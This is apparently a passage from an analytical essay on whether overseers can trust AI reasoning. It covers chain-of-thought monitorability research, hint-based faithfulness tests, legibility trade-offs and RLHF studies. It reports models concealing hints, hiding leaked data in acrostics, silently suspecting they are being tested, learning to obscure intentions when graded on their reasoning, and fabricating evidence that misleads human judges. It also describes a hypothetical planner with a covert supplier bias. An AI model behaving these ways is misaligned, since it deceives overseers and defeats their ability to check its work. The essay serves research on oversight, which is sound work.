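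Trust in Lean also depends on its record. The commentator on theHigherGeometer's page says this record is good, "BUT we are in uncharted territory here". Lean earned much of it on proofs that people wrote, or at least read. Models now produce proofs of many millions of lines, and some models may be good at finding bugs in Lean.

The third step is that a record can be better evidence than an explanation. It often is, but an overseer who has both should use both. Suppose a doctor consults two systems about which of two drugs to give. System A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons. System B is right 80% of the time and gives reasons. If they disagree and their errors are independent, the odds that A is right are 0.99 × 0.2 to 0.01 × 0.8, or about 25 to 1. Then the doctor reads B's reason, that the patient is allergic to the drug A recommended, and confirms the allergy in the notes. If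 she would find an objection this strong fifty times as often when A is wrong as when A is right, the odds that A is right fall to about 1 to 2, and she should follow B.

If B can make up objections that the doctor can't see through, she might find an apparently decisive one only twice as often when A is wrong as when A is right. The odds would still be about 12 to 1 in A's favour after she found one, so reading the explanation would mostly give her a chance to be talked out of the right answer. When A has a good track record, an explanation adds useful information only if the reader can tell good reasons from bad ones.

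Sometimes the overseer can build a track record for a new kind of plan by trying it on a small scale, as when a delivery firm sends one van along a strange route for a week. A town can't try out a reservoir, so its council has to read the plan and be able to follow the reasons for it.

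## Whether stronger reasoning is harder to read

How much a legibility requirement reduces capability depends on how readable a system's plans would be without it. If the best planner a town can hire already explains its reasoning in a way the council can follow, the town loses nothing by requiring this. If the best planners reason in ways that people can't follow, the town has to accept a worse plan or pay for a translation. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became unreadable, but they tested only one family of models on school mathematics. Researchers have since measured the readability of many more models, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they had different readers in mind.

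### Clear to people, or useful to models

DeepSeek R1, a model released in January 2025, writes a long chain of thought before each answer. Other developers train smaller models on these chains of thought, or traces. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked whether the traces that teach a small model best are also the ones people find clearest.

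The researchers used questions about which events overlapped in time. Each question came with a passage of facts, one or two of which were needed to answer it. They collected R1's traces for training questions it had answered correctly, then made three alternatives. GPT-4o mini summarised each trace in under 100 words and, separately, wrote an explanation of the answer. For the third, a simple program picked out the relevant facts, so its traces were always correct. They trained four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each type of trace and tested them on 950 new questions.

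R1's own traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The program's correct traces did worse than the summaries and the explanations.

The researchers then had 100 people rate the traces, 25 for each type. Each person read five questions with their answers and traces, and gave ratings from 1 to 5.

| | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
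| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning fits the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

So people found the traces that taught best the least clear and those that taught worst the clearest. This is weaker evidence against legibility requirements than it sounds. R1's traces still scored above the midpoint for clarity, so people found them more exhausting than incomprehensible. The accuracy results measure how well a trace teaches another model, and R1 might have reasoned just as well if it had written more clearly. The raters also judged only how clear the traces felt. Nobody planted mistakes to test whether raters would catch them, so the ratings can't distinguish legibility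 from false legibility.

Bhambri and colleagues recommend using traces only to improve performance and writing separate explanations for people. In their experiment, this would not reduce accuracy, since a developer could train on R1's raw traces and show users the summaries. But an overseer reading a summary has to trust that it leaves out nothing important, as with Kim and Lee's translator.

### Finishing another model's reasoning

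A company running thousands of AI agents will probably have a cheaper model read their reasoning, because people would take too long. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, by Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, therefore measures how much use a weaker model can make of a trace. The researchers collected 84,396 traces by giving 12 openly available models the same 7,033 problems, a mixture of competition mathematics, law-school logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They call their measure transfer utility and calculate it like this:

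1. Take a trace that led to the right answer and split it into sentences.
2. Give a weak model the problem and the opening of the trace, and let it finish the reasoning and answer.
3. Repeat this with longer and longer openings, adding three sentences at a time.
4. Work out *μ*(*x*), the share of problems the weak model gets right after seeing the first *x*% of a trace, averaged over two weak models.
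5. Average *μ*(*x*) over the whole length of the trace, from 2% to 100%.

Suppose we check the weak model's accuracy at only four points. After reading a quarter, half, three quarters and all of model A's traces, it is right 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of the time, so A scores the average, 67.5%. With model B's traces the figures are 30%, 30%, 35% and 90%, so B scores about 46%. The weak model reaches 90% with either model's full traces, but B's help little until they more or less state the answer.

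A trace that opened with the answer would get a very high score, so the researchers also measured how evenly the help arrives. They recorded the point at which the weak model first got each problem right and calculated the entropy of those points, scaled from 0 to 1. The entropy is 0 if every first success comes at the same point and 1 if they are spread evenly along the trace. The researchers also recalculated the main score using only openings in which the right answer hadn't yet appeared, and the ranking of models stayed much the same.

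| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for short traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
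| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

The paper provides weak evidence that better models write less usable reasoning. Its abstract says that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fits that pattern, since it is the most accurate and ranks second to last for transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the third and fourth most accurate, rank first and third. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but correlating the twelve models' ranks in the table gives only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models.

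Length looks more important. The four models with the longest traces also rank highest on transfer utility, and the correlation between length and transfer utility is 0.68. OpenReasoning-32B used an average of 5,716 tokens (words or parts of words) per trace, against 686 for Gemma-3-12B, so half of one of its traces provides much more text to work from. The ranking stays fairly similar after the researchers adjust for length, so length explains only part of it. They think efficient models such as GPT-OSS-120B leave out steps that a strong model doesn't need but a weak one does.

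The researchers also tested whether a weak model could judge if a trace was correct, which is a different task from finishing a correct one. They gave the model complete traces, some of which reached a wrong answer. Some of the errors were the original model's own, and a larger model had inserted the others and carried them through to the end of the trace.

In mathematics, the weak model was much better at judging traces from models with high transfer utility. The researchers scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the judge misses wrong traces or flags right ones. On the models' own errors, the weak model scored 0.85 with DeepSeek-R1's traces and 0.80 with Kimi-K2's, but only 0.47 with GPT-OSS-120B's and 0.63 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's. An overseer relying on this weak model could therefore be better off with a less accurate planner whose mistakes it can find.

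The logic puzzles gave a more mixed result. With inserted errors, higher transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught. A reader would therefore reject fewer good plans but wouldn't stop any more bad ones. In science, no relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for length. They suggest that the weak model lacked the facts it needed, and a longer trace doesn't help a reader who can't tell whether the chemistry in it is correct.

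Ordinary training may do little to encourage usable reasoning. The researchers scored the traces with three reward models, which developers use to grade a model's work during training. On problems that all twelve models had solved, the scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility.

In these results, the readers were weak models, not people, and the reasoning came from openly available models, because the big companies usually show outsiders only summaries of their models' reasoning. A company can read its own models' full reasoning, though. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, used a capable model to rate whether a person could follow a trace and whether it contained everything that person would need to reach the same answer. Several frontier models did well on both. This needn't contradict the poor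 result for GPT-OSS-120B, because a capable rater may fill in a missing step without noticing that a weaker reader couldn't.

### Detecting what a model did

An overseer who only wants to know whether a model cheated may not need to follow all of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which describes the study *Monitoring Monitorability*, measures how well a second model, the monitor, can detect such behavior from a chain of thought. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds. In the first kind, researchers change the task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning that the hint affected the answer. In the second, experts list the few ways of solving a problem, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In the third, researchers can independently establish that the model did something, such as reward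 hacking, and the monitor has to detect it.

The score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, is called g-mean² and multiplies two rates:

share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags × share of cases without it that the monitor clears.

A monitor that flags 80% of reward hacks and clears 90% of honest attempts scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of attempts at random scores 0.25.

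The tests with hints need to account for answers the model would have given without the hint. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 20% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it. The hint explains only 30 of those 50 percentage points, so failing to find it in the other 20 shouldn't count against the monitor. If the hint has no effect, there is nothing to detect. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, admit that their original method handled this badly. It kept every problem where the hint seemed to have some effect, and about half of the problems with no real effect pass that test by chance.

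In a test of deliberate underperformance, the earlier scoring method had made one model seem to become much harder to monitor late in training. The researchers now use 60% of the samples to choose the problems and the other 40% to calculate the score. Under the new method, late in training there were too few problems left to report any score, so the apparent decline in monitorability was mostly noise.

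OpenAI found that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at actions and answers. Monitorability barely changed over two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs, apart from rising near the start. However, monitorability was very low on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

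Longer reasoning might be easier to monitor because training favours whatever text helps the model reach a high-scoring answer. When a task is too hard to do without writing, the useful steps therefore have to appear somewhere in the text. A model that can do the task internally has less need to write them down.

### Paying for a smaller model that writes more

A larger model does more computing for each token it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. To test whether this makes larger models harder to monitor, OpenAI trained a series of models, the largest using about a hundred times as much computing in its initial training as the smallest. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran it at several levels of reasoning effort. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the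 performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

Running the smaller model this way takes more computing, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Suppose a large model uses 10 units of computing per token and a small one uses 1. The large model solves 70% of a set of problems using 1,000 tokens, or 10,000 units, per problem. The small model needs 15,000 tokens, or 15,000 units, per problem to solve the same share, which is 50% more computing. With 15,000 units per problem, the large model could write 1,500 tokens and might solve 72%. Choosing the small model on that budget would therefore lower accuracy by two percentage points.

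OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra computing and the lost accuracy, and describes the lost accuracy as small. It doesn't include the longer wait for an answer, which could matter a good deal to someone whose model writes fifteen times as many tokens. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

This tax differs from Kirchner and colleagues' legibility tax because nobody trained the small model to write clearly. The model relies on its written steps to do the task, so there is less reason to suspect that they are there to please the reader. This option exists only when a small model can do the job, so it wouldn't help the council if only the largest model could design the reservoir.

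Asking questions afterwards may take less compute, because an overseer can ask only about the plans that worry her. OpenAI had its models answer follow-up questions, such as whether they had relied on a hint, while they could still see their earlier reasoning. The reasoning they wrote before answering helped the monitor, especially when the original reasoning was short. The answers alone helped less.

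### Why the results seem to disagree

| | Reader | What the reader did | What was easier to read or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhambri and colleagues | A person | Rated how clear the reasoning felt | Short, orderly text |
| *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* | A small model | Finished the reasoning | Mostly longer traces |
| OpenAI | A more capable model | Detected something the model had done | Longer reasoning |

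Much of the disagreement is about length. A long trace contains more steps and more evidence, which helps monitoring software, but the people in the first study found R1's traces tiring. A council might do best to give its monitoring software the full text and its members a summary.

How much a missing step matters also depends on the reader. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can fill in that step loses nothing. When the missing steps are harder, a trace could be easy for a strong monitor to check but useless to a weak one. This is one reason OpenAI's good results might not hold for a small, cheap monitor.

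The evidence still conflicts on whether ability itself makes reasoning harder to use. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is −0.39, and it barely shrinks, to −0.37, when the researchers adjust for length. But OpenAI found that more reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability. OpenAI's comparison is cleaner because it follows the same model through training, whereas the other compares models from seven developers that write differently. Still, two training runs aren't enough to predict what will happen with the next generation of models, and OpenAI said at the time that much larger runs might reduce monitorability.

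### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in September, reported that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mostly because, at the same medium effort setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and more often wrote almost nothing. When Astra reasoned at length, most of the difference disappeared. In a few tests, including one about destructive actions, its reasoning was still less informative or less clear than Sol's at the same length.

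A monitor that could see only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, but one that could see everything generally did worse with Astra. The reason for the better result was not always reassuring. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them badly. It usually put them in conspicuous comments in a web page's code, while Sol used subtle hiding places such as acrostics and image captions.

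The UK AI Security Institute looked more directly at how readable Astra's reasoning is. According to the system card, it found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol and uses more phrases whose meaning is unclear. People can generally still understand the reasoning, and some of the unclear phrases would probably make sense to someone who knew the context. The institute had tested only single exchanges, but it has preliminary evidence that the reasoning gets harder to read later in long tasks.

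It also measured how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. On competition mathematics, it put Astra's "time horizon" at 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 for Sol. A time horizon is roughly how long a person would need for problems the model solves half the time. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. But even a much smaller increase would mean that Astra can do more of its work where no one can read it.

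People disagree about the cause of the decline. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, who attributes it to a jump in intelligence rather than to a change in the model's design or to training that directly targeted the chain of thought. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, adds that models now use their reasoning to deal with tools, people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

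The same article doubts that greater intelligence explains all of it. It estimates that a model with Astra's general abilities would have a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning. One possible explanation is recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model process the same text several times before it writes anything. Pachocki replies that the longest chain of computing steps in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and OpenAI says the technique had little effect on monitorability. Outsiders can't check this. If OpenAI is right, the capability lost by requiring readable reasoning will probably keep growing as models improve. If recurrent depth is to blame, a developer could regain some readability by giving it up.

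Developers mostly advise against rewarding a model for writing fuller and clearer reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", all else equal, because monitoring works only if the text matches what the model does. Guan and colleagues say OpenAI tries to avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought for similar reasons.

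## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An overseer who reads a model's chain of thought to learn why it chose a plan assumes that the stated reasons are the real ones. That assumption can be false even if every sentence in the text is clear and correct. Researchers can rarely compare the text with the real reasons, which are encoded in the network's internal numbers. But they can supply a reason themselves and check whether the model reports it.

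### The hint test

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random and ask again, this time starting with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the suggested option.
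4. Check whether its explanation mentions the professor. A second model usually does this.

Suppose a model is asked whether iron, copper, tin or gold melts at the lowest temperature, and it correctly answers tin. When the prompt adds that a professor thinks the answer is copper, the model writes that copper is soft and easy to work, so its atoms must be loosely bound, and then answers copper. The hint is the only difference between the two prompts, so it presumably changed the answer, but the explanation doesn't mention it. If the model switches on 40 questions out of 100 and mentions the professor in 10 of those 40, its faithfulness score is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the hint didn't change the model's answer.

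*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) points out that this establishes less than people often assume. The answer changed and the text didn't mention the hint, but that doesn't show that the model settled on copper first and made up the argument afterwards. The hint may have led it to think about copper's softness, and that argument may then have produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can affect the answer partly through the written reasoning, even when that reasoning never mentions the hint. They would call such an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful.

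The researchers also had three small models explain themselves repeatedly. In 16 tries, one model mentioned the professor at least once about 90% of the time, and the researchers take this as a sign that explanations often omit hints because they are too short. But a 13% chance of a mention in each explanation would produce that figure, and an overseer usually reads only one. Extra tries hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or when black squares marked the suggested answer. Why an explanation omits the hint may not matter much to an overseer, who needs to know if the main thing in copper's favour was a professor's opinion.

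Sometimes researchers can look inside a model and find that it made up its argument. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from the 4 and worked backwards, writing down an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

### How often models mention the hint

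Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2023. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that they built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. This feature affected the models' answers, but their explanations never mentioned it. In one version, the options in the example questions were rearranged so that the right answer was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position on a new question, and never gave the arrangement as a reason. Even when that option was wrong, they wrote a detailed argument for it.

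Those models had not been specially trained to reason before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested two models that had. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Further reinforcement learning on correct answers raised these rates modestly, then stopped helping. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Unfaithful explanations were also longer than faithful ones, so an overseer can't assume that a thorough explanation is faithful.

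Young gave similar hints to 12 openly available models. The rate at which they acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how a developer had trained the model than on its size. It also varied with the type of hint. Models acknowledged a user's opinion 53.9% of the time, but an appeal to consistency only 35.5% of the time.

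These percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young classified the same 10,276 responses in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Keywords are a crude measure, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an overseer who reads only the final answer misses a good deal of what was in the reasoning.

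The newest results come from *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026), which tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers hid a wrong answer in the metadata around science questions that each model could answer correctly at least half the time. All eleven models chose the wrong answer more often with this hint than without it. The researchers measured concealment as the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without mentioning it, minus the share on which it chose the same answer with no hint. The result was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 3 for GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but concealed them at about the average rate, so a model that is easily influenced by hints doesn't necessarily conceal them more.

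Dhoot and colleagues also compared successive stages in the training of OLMo-3, a model whose developer publishes its intermediate versions. After the stage that trained it to imitate examples, OLMo-3 followed hints most often and was most open about it. It often worked out the right answer, noticed that the hint disagreed, and wrote that it would go with the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse responses, it followed fewer hints. But when it did follow one, it tended to construct a derivation that ended in the hinted answer and present it as its own idea, which made the wrong hints it followed harder to notice. This is only one family of models, so other training methods may have different effects.

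Real business plans don't contain planted hints, but models also give unfaithful reasons without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which models answered yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) looked at cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The step-by-step reasoning was 96% as similar in these cases as when the answer stayed the same, so it probably didn't determine the answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly along with its answer.

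### Reasoning that a model can't do without

METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, replied in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) that these hints are too easy. METR thinks of a chain of thought as scratch paper, not a report. A model doesn't need scratch paper to copy a professor's answer, but it may need some to decode a harder hint.

METR gave models math problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to each answer, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to an email thread containing a riddle. METR also asked each model to decode the clues without writing anything first, to find out which ones required a chain of thought.

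METR judged the model's reasoning by two standards. Strict faithfulness requires the model to acknowledge that it used a clue. Relaxed faithfulness also accepts reasoning that shows every major step, even if it misstates where those steps came from. METR illustrates the difference with a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2.

| What the model writes | Strictly faithful? | Faithful in the relaxed sense? |
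|---|---|---|
| It dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, which is 16. Later it adds 7 and answers 23. | No | Yes |
| The image seems to indicate 23, so it answers 23. | Yes | Yes |
| Divine inspiration tells it that the answer is 23. | No | No |

In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't decode silently, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly failed the relaxed standard. By the strict standard, the models were unreliable even with difficult clues. So the models nearly always showed their working, but an overseer who believed everything they wrote could still have been misled.

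A separate model, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well with trivial clues, perhaps because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when the reasoning shows no real work. That accuracy would be less useful where misbehaviour is rare. If one run in a thousand used a clue, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore.

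Later work mostly supports the reply. When Dhoot and colleagues made their hints hard to decode, most models hardly ever followed them without saying so. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of them but nearly always wrote that it was doing so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) plants errors in a model's reasoning to see whether they carry through to the answer. It too finds that the role of the reasoning depends on how hard the task is.

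Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often wrote out how they decoded a hint when they could have done it silently. This helps overseers but could easily change, because the task doesn't force a model to write those steps. The researchers hadn't told the models to conceal anything. They also can't say whether models ignored difficult hints because they couldn't decode them or because reasoning at length made them less likely to cheat.

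METR's argument is strongest for misbehaviour that takes planning, such as covert sabotage, and gives less assurance about simple thoughts that affect what a model does. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools on Claude Mythos Preview and found that the model suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Such a suspicion doesn't require written reasoning, but it could make good behaviour in tests a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

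Models also need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks than before. GPT-6 Astra, which can do far more without writing than its predecessor, was released too late to be included in any of these hint tests. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. They found that better base models can reason more without writing, and that reinforcement learning can give a model more control over what it writes.

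### When the real reasons matter

The planner's real reasons matter mostly when a plan has effects the overseer can't check, because she then has to rely partly on the planner's judgement and aims.

A proof is the clearest case where the model's real reasons don't matter, because its steps are valid or invalid however the model found them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* notes that models sometimes make a mistake in a written step, correct it internally and reach the right answer anyway. A careful reader would reject that solution and lose a correct answer, but she wouldn't end up believing something false. The real reasons do matter if she wants to predict how the model will do on the next problem, because copying a proof from a leaked answer file shows little about the model's ability to find another.

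A doctor can check only part of a model's medical recommendation. She can look up the dose and the patient's allergies, but she may have consulted the model because she isn't sure how to weigh the symptoms. Suppose the patient has one of two illnesses, and the family doctor's note suggests the first. Such notes are right 70% of the time, and the model is right 80% of the time when it assesses the symptoms without relying on the note. If it does that and reaches the same diagnosis, the chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the first illness is about 90% likely. But if the model followed the note and then wrote an argument about the symptoms, the first illness is still only 70% likely, and the doctor wrongly thinks she has a second opinion.

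She can run her own hint test by deleting the note and asking again. If the model now names the other illness, the note probably decided its first answer. This takes little effort, but it works only for influences she thinks to remove. Some medical researchers may trust the written reasoning more than these results support. An earlier version of the same paper, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model.

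The real reasons matter most in a long business plan. Suppose a model writes a five-year plan for a supermarket chain and has to choose 50 times between suppliers that seem about equally good. Each time, it picks the one that uses software from the model's own developer. It gives true and sensible reasons for every choice, and a reviewer who checks them one by one finds nothing wrong. After five years, the chain depends on that one company. The reviewer could have found the pattern by counting the choices, but only if she had already suspected that bias.

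METR's argument helps with part of this problem, because a scheme to make the chain dependent would probably take enough planning to leave traces in the reasoning. But a preference for one kind of supplier is about as simple as a professor's hint, and could tip all 50 choices without the model ever writing it down.

The planner's reasons also affect what happens once the plan no longer fits the circumstances, especially if the same model carries it out. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a game-playing program whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. Seeking the coin and running to the right looked the same until somebody moved the coin. Similarly, a model that chose suppliers for their reliability and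 one that chose them for their software might write identical plans but respond quite differently when a supplier changes its software.

Knowing the real reasons wouldn't make a plan safe, of course. The German foresters presumably believed theirs.

### Rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable

An overseer who tries to reward honest reasons in training can reward only reasons that look honest to her. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported that rewarding models for acceptable-looking reasoning has led some to hide their intentions while still misbehaving. They think developers may have to accept a somewhat less capable or more expensive model to avoid this.

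OpenAI's policy is not to grade a model's reasoning in training. Anthropic now treats exposing the reasoning to the reward as an error, though its priorities were less clear when it trained Claude Opus 4. Both companies have since exposed reasoning to the reward by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a technical fault that did this in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same fault had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing.

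Redwood Research thinks checking 100 random episodes would probably have caught the fault, which affected 8% of episodes. Checkers who knew what to look for would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing it. The same check would almost certainly have missed an earlier fault in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 1 episode in 10,000. Anthropic doesn't rely much on readable reasoning when it argues that its models are safe, which limits the damage to its argument but may also explain why it didn't check.

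In 2026, OpenAI discovered that it had mistakenly let grading models see the reasoning in some of the training attempts for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found this using a system it had built to search for such mistakes. OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little harm, because the grades barely depended on the reasoning and monitorability scores stayed about the same. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news had raised.

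The remaining concern is rare events. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while keeping it, and average scores would hardly change. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed something of this kind at around 3%.

Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough. Redwood Research points out that rewarding a model's final output can also change how it reasons, and that developers train new models partly on text from old ones, which could pass on any habit of concealment. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting a model reason freely and requiring only a readable result. This assumes that training can change the result without changing the reasoning. If it can't, a developer who rewards only clear, acceptable plans may also teach the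 model to leave awkward thoughts out of its reasoning.

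## Explanations that persuade without being right

An overseer who can't learn a planner's real reasons can still protect herself by finding the mistakes in its plan. Training the planner on her approval could weaken that protection, because on a hard task a confident tone, plenty of detail and a tidy argument may be easier to learn than being right. If the planner learns to produce these features faster than she learns to see through them, more and more of its bad plans will look good to her.

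O'Neill had a similar worry about professionals who write for outsiders, but training makes the adjustment automatically and many thousands of times.

Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and its overseer approves 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, or 65% overall. If the model learns to be right 60% of the time, overall approval rises to 70%. If it instead learns to present its wrong answers so well that she approves 70% of them, overall approval rises to 80%, so training will favour better presentation. But if she approves only 45% of the better-presented wrong answers, overall approval rises only to 67.5%, and the model gains more by being right more often.

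The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the overseer can learn to recognize explanations that are polished but wrong. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier kept up with its sneaky prover, but it needed an answer key to do so. An overseer without one can learn only from the mistakes that are discovered.

### An experiment with people as judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this argument in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of approval training. People are too slow to judge every attempt, so developers normally train a second model to predict human ratings and use its predictions as the reward.

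In the reading task, a small language model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Thirty-five paid readers, including teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

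Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways. One reward imitated people's ratings of answers to this kind of question, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on simple tests.

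| | Reading, task ratings | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training on the task ratings barely improved the models' accuracy, and afterwards people judged the reading answers less accurately than chance. They put in no less effort, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs and writing slightly more tests.

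The reading model had always made up evidence, but after training it contradicted itself less and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics that persuaded one judge its answer was right. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so judges gave up following the logic and relied on their tests. One judge was certain a program was correct after it passed all four tests the judge had written, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set. Approval rose while the programs became harder to read, so training on approval doesn't necessarily make work even look clearer.

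When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose and judges accepted far fewer extra mistakes. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. During training, the code cut each story off so early that about 86–88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text. The reward model didn't see the story at all. So the model answering the questions usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't reward it for being right. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

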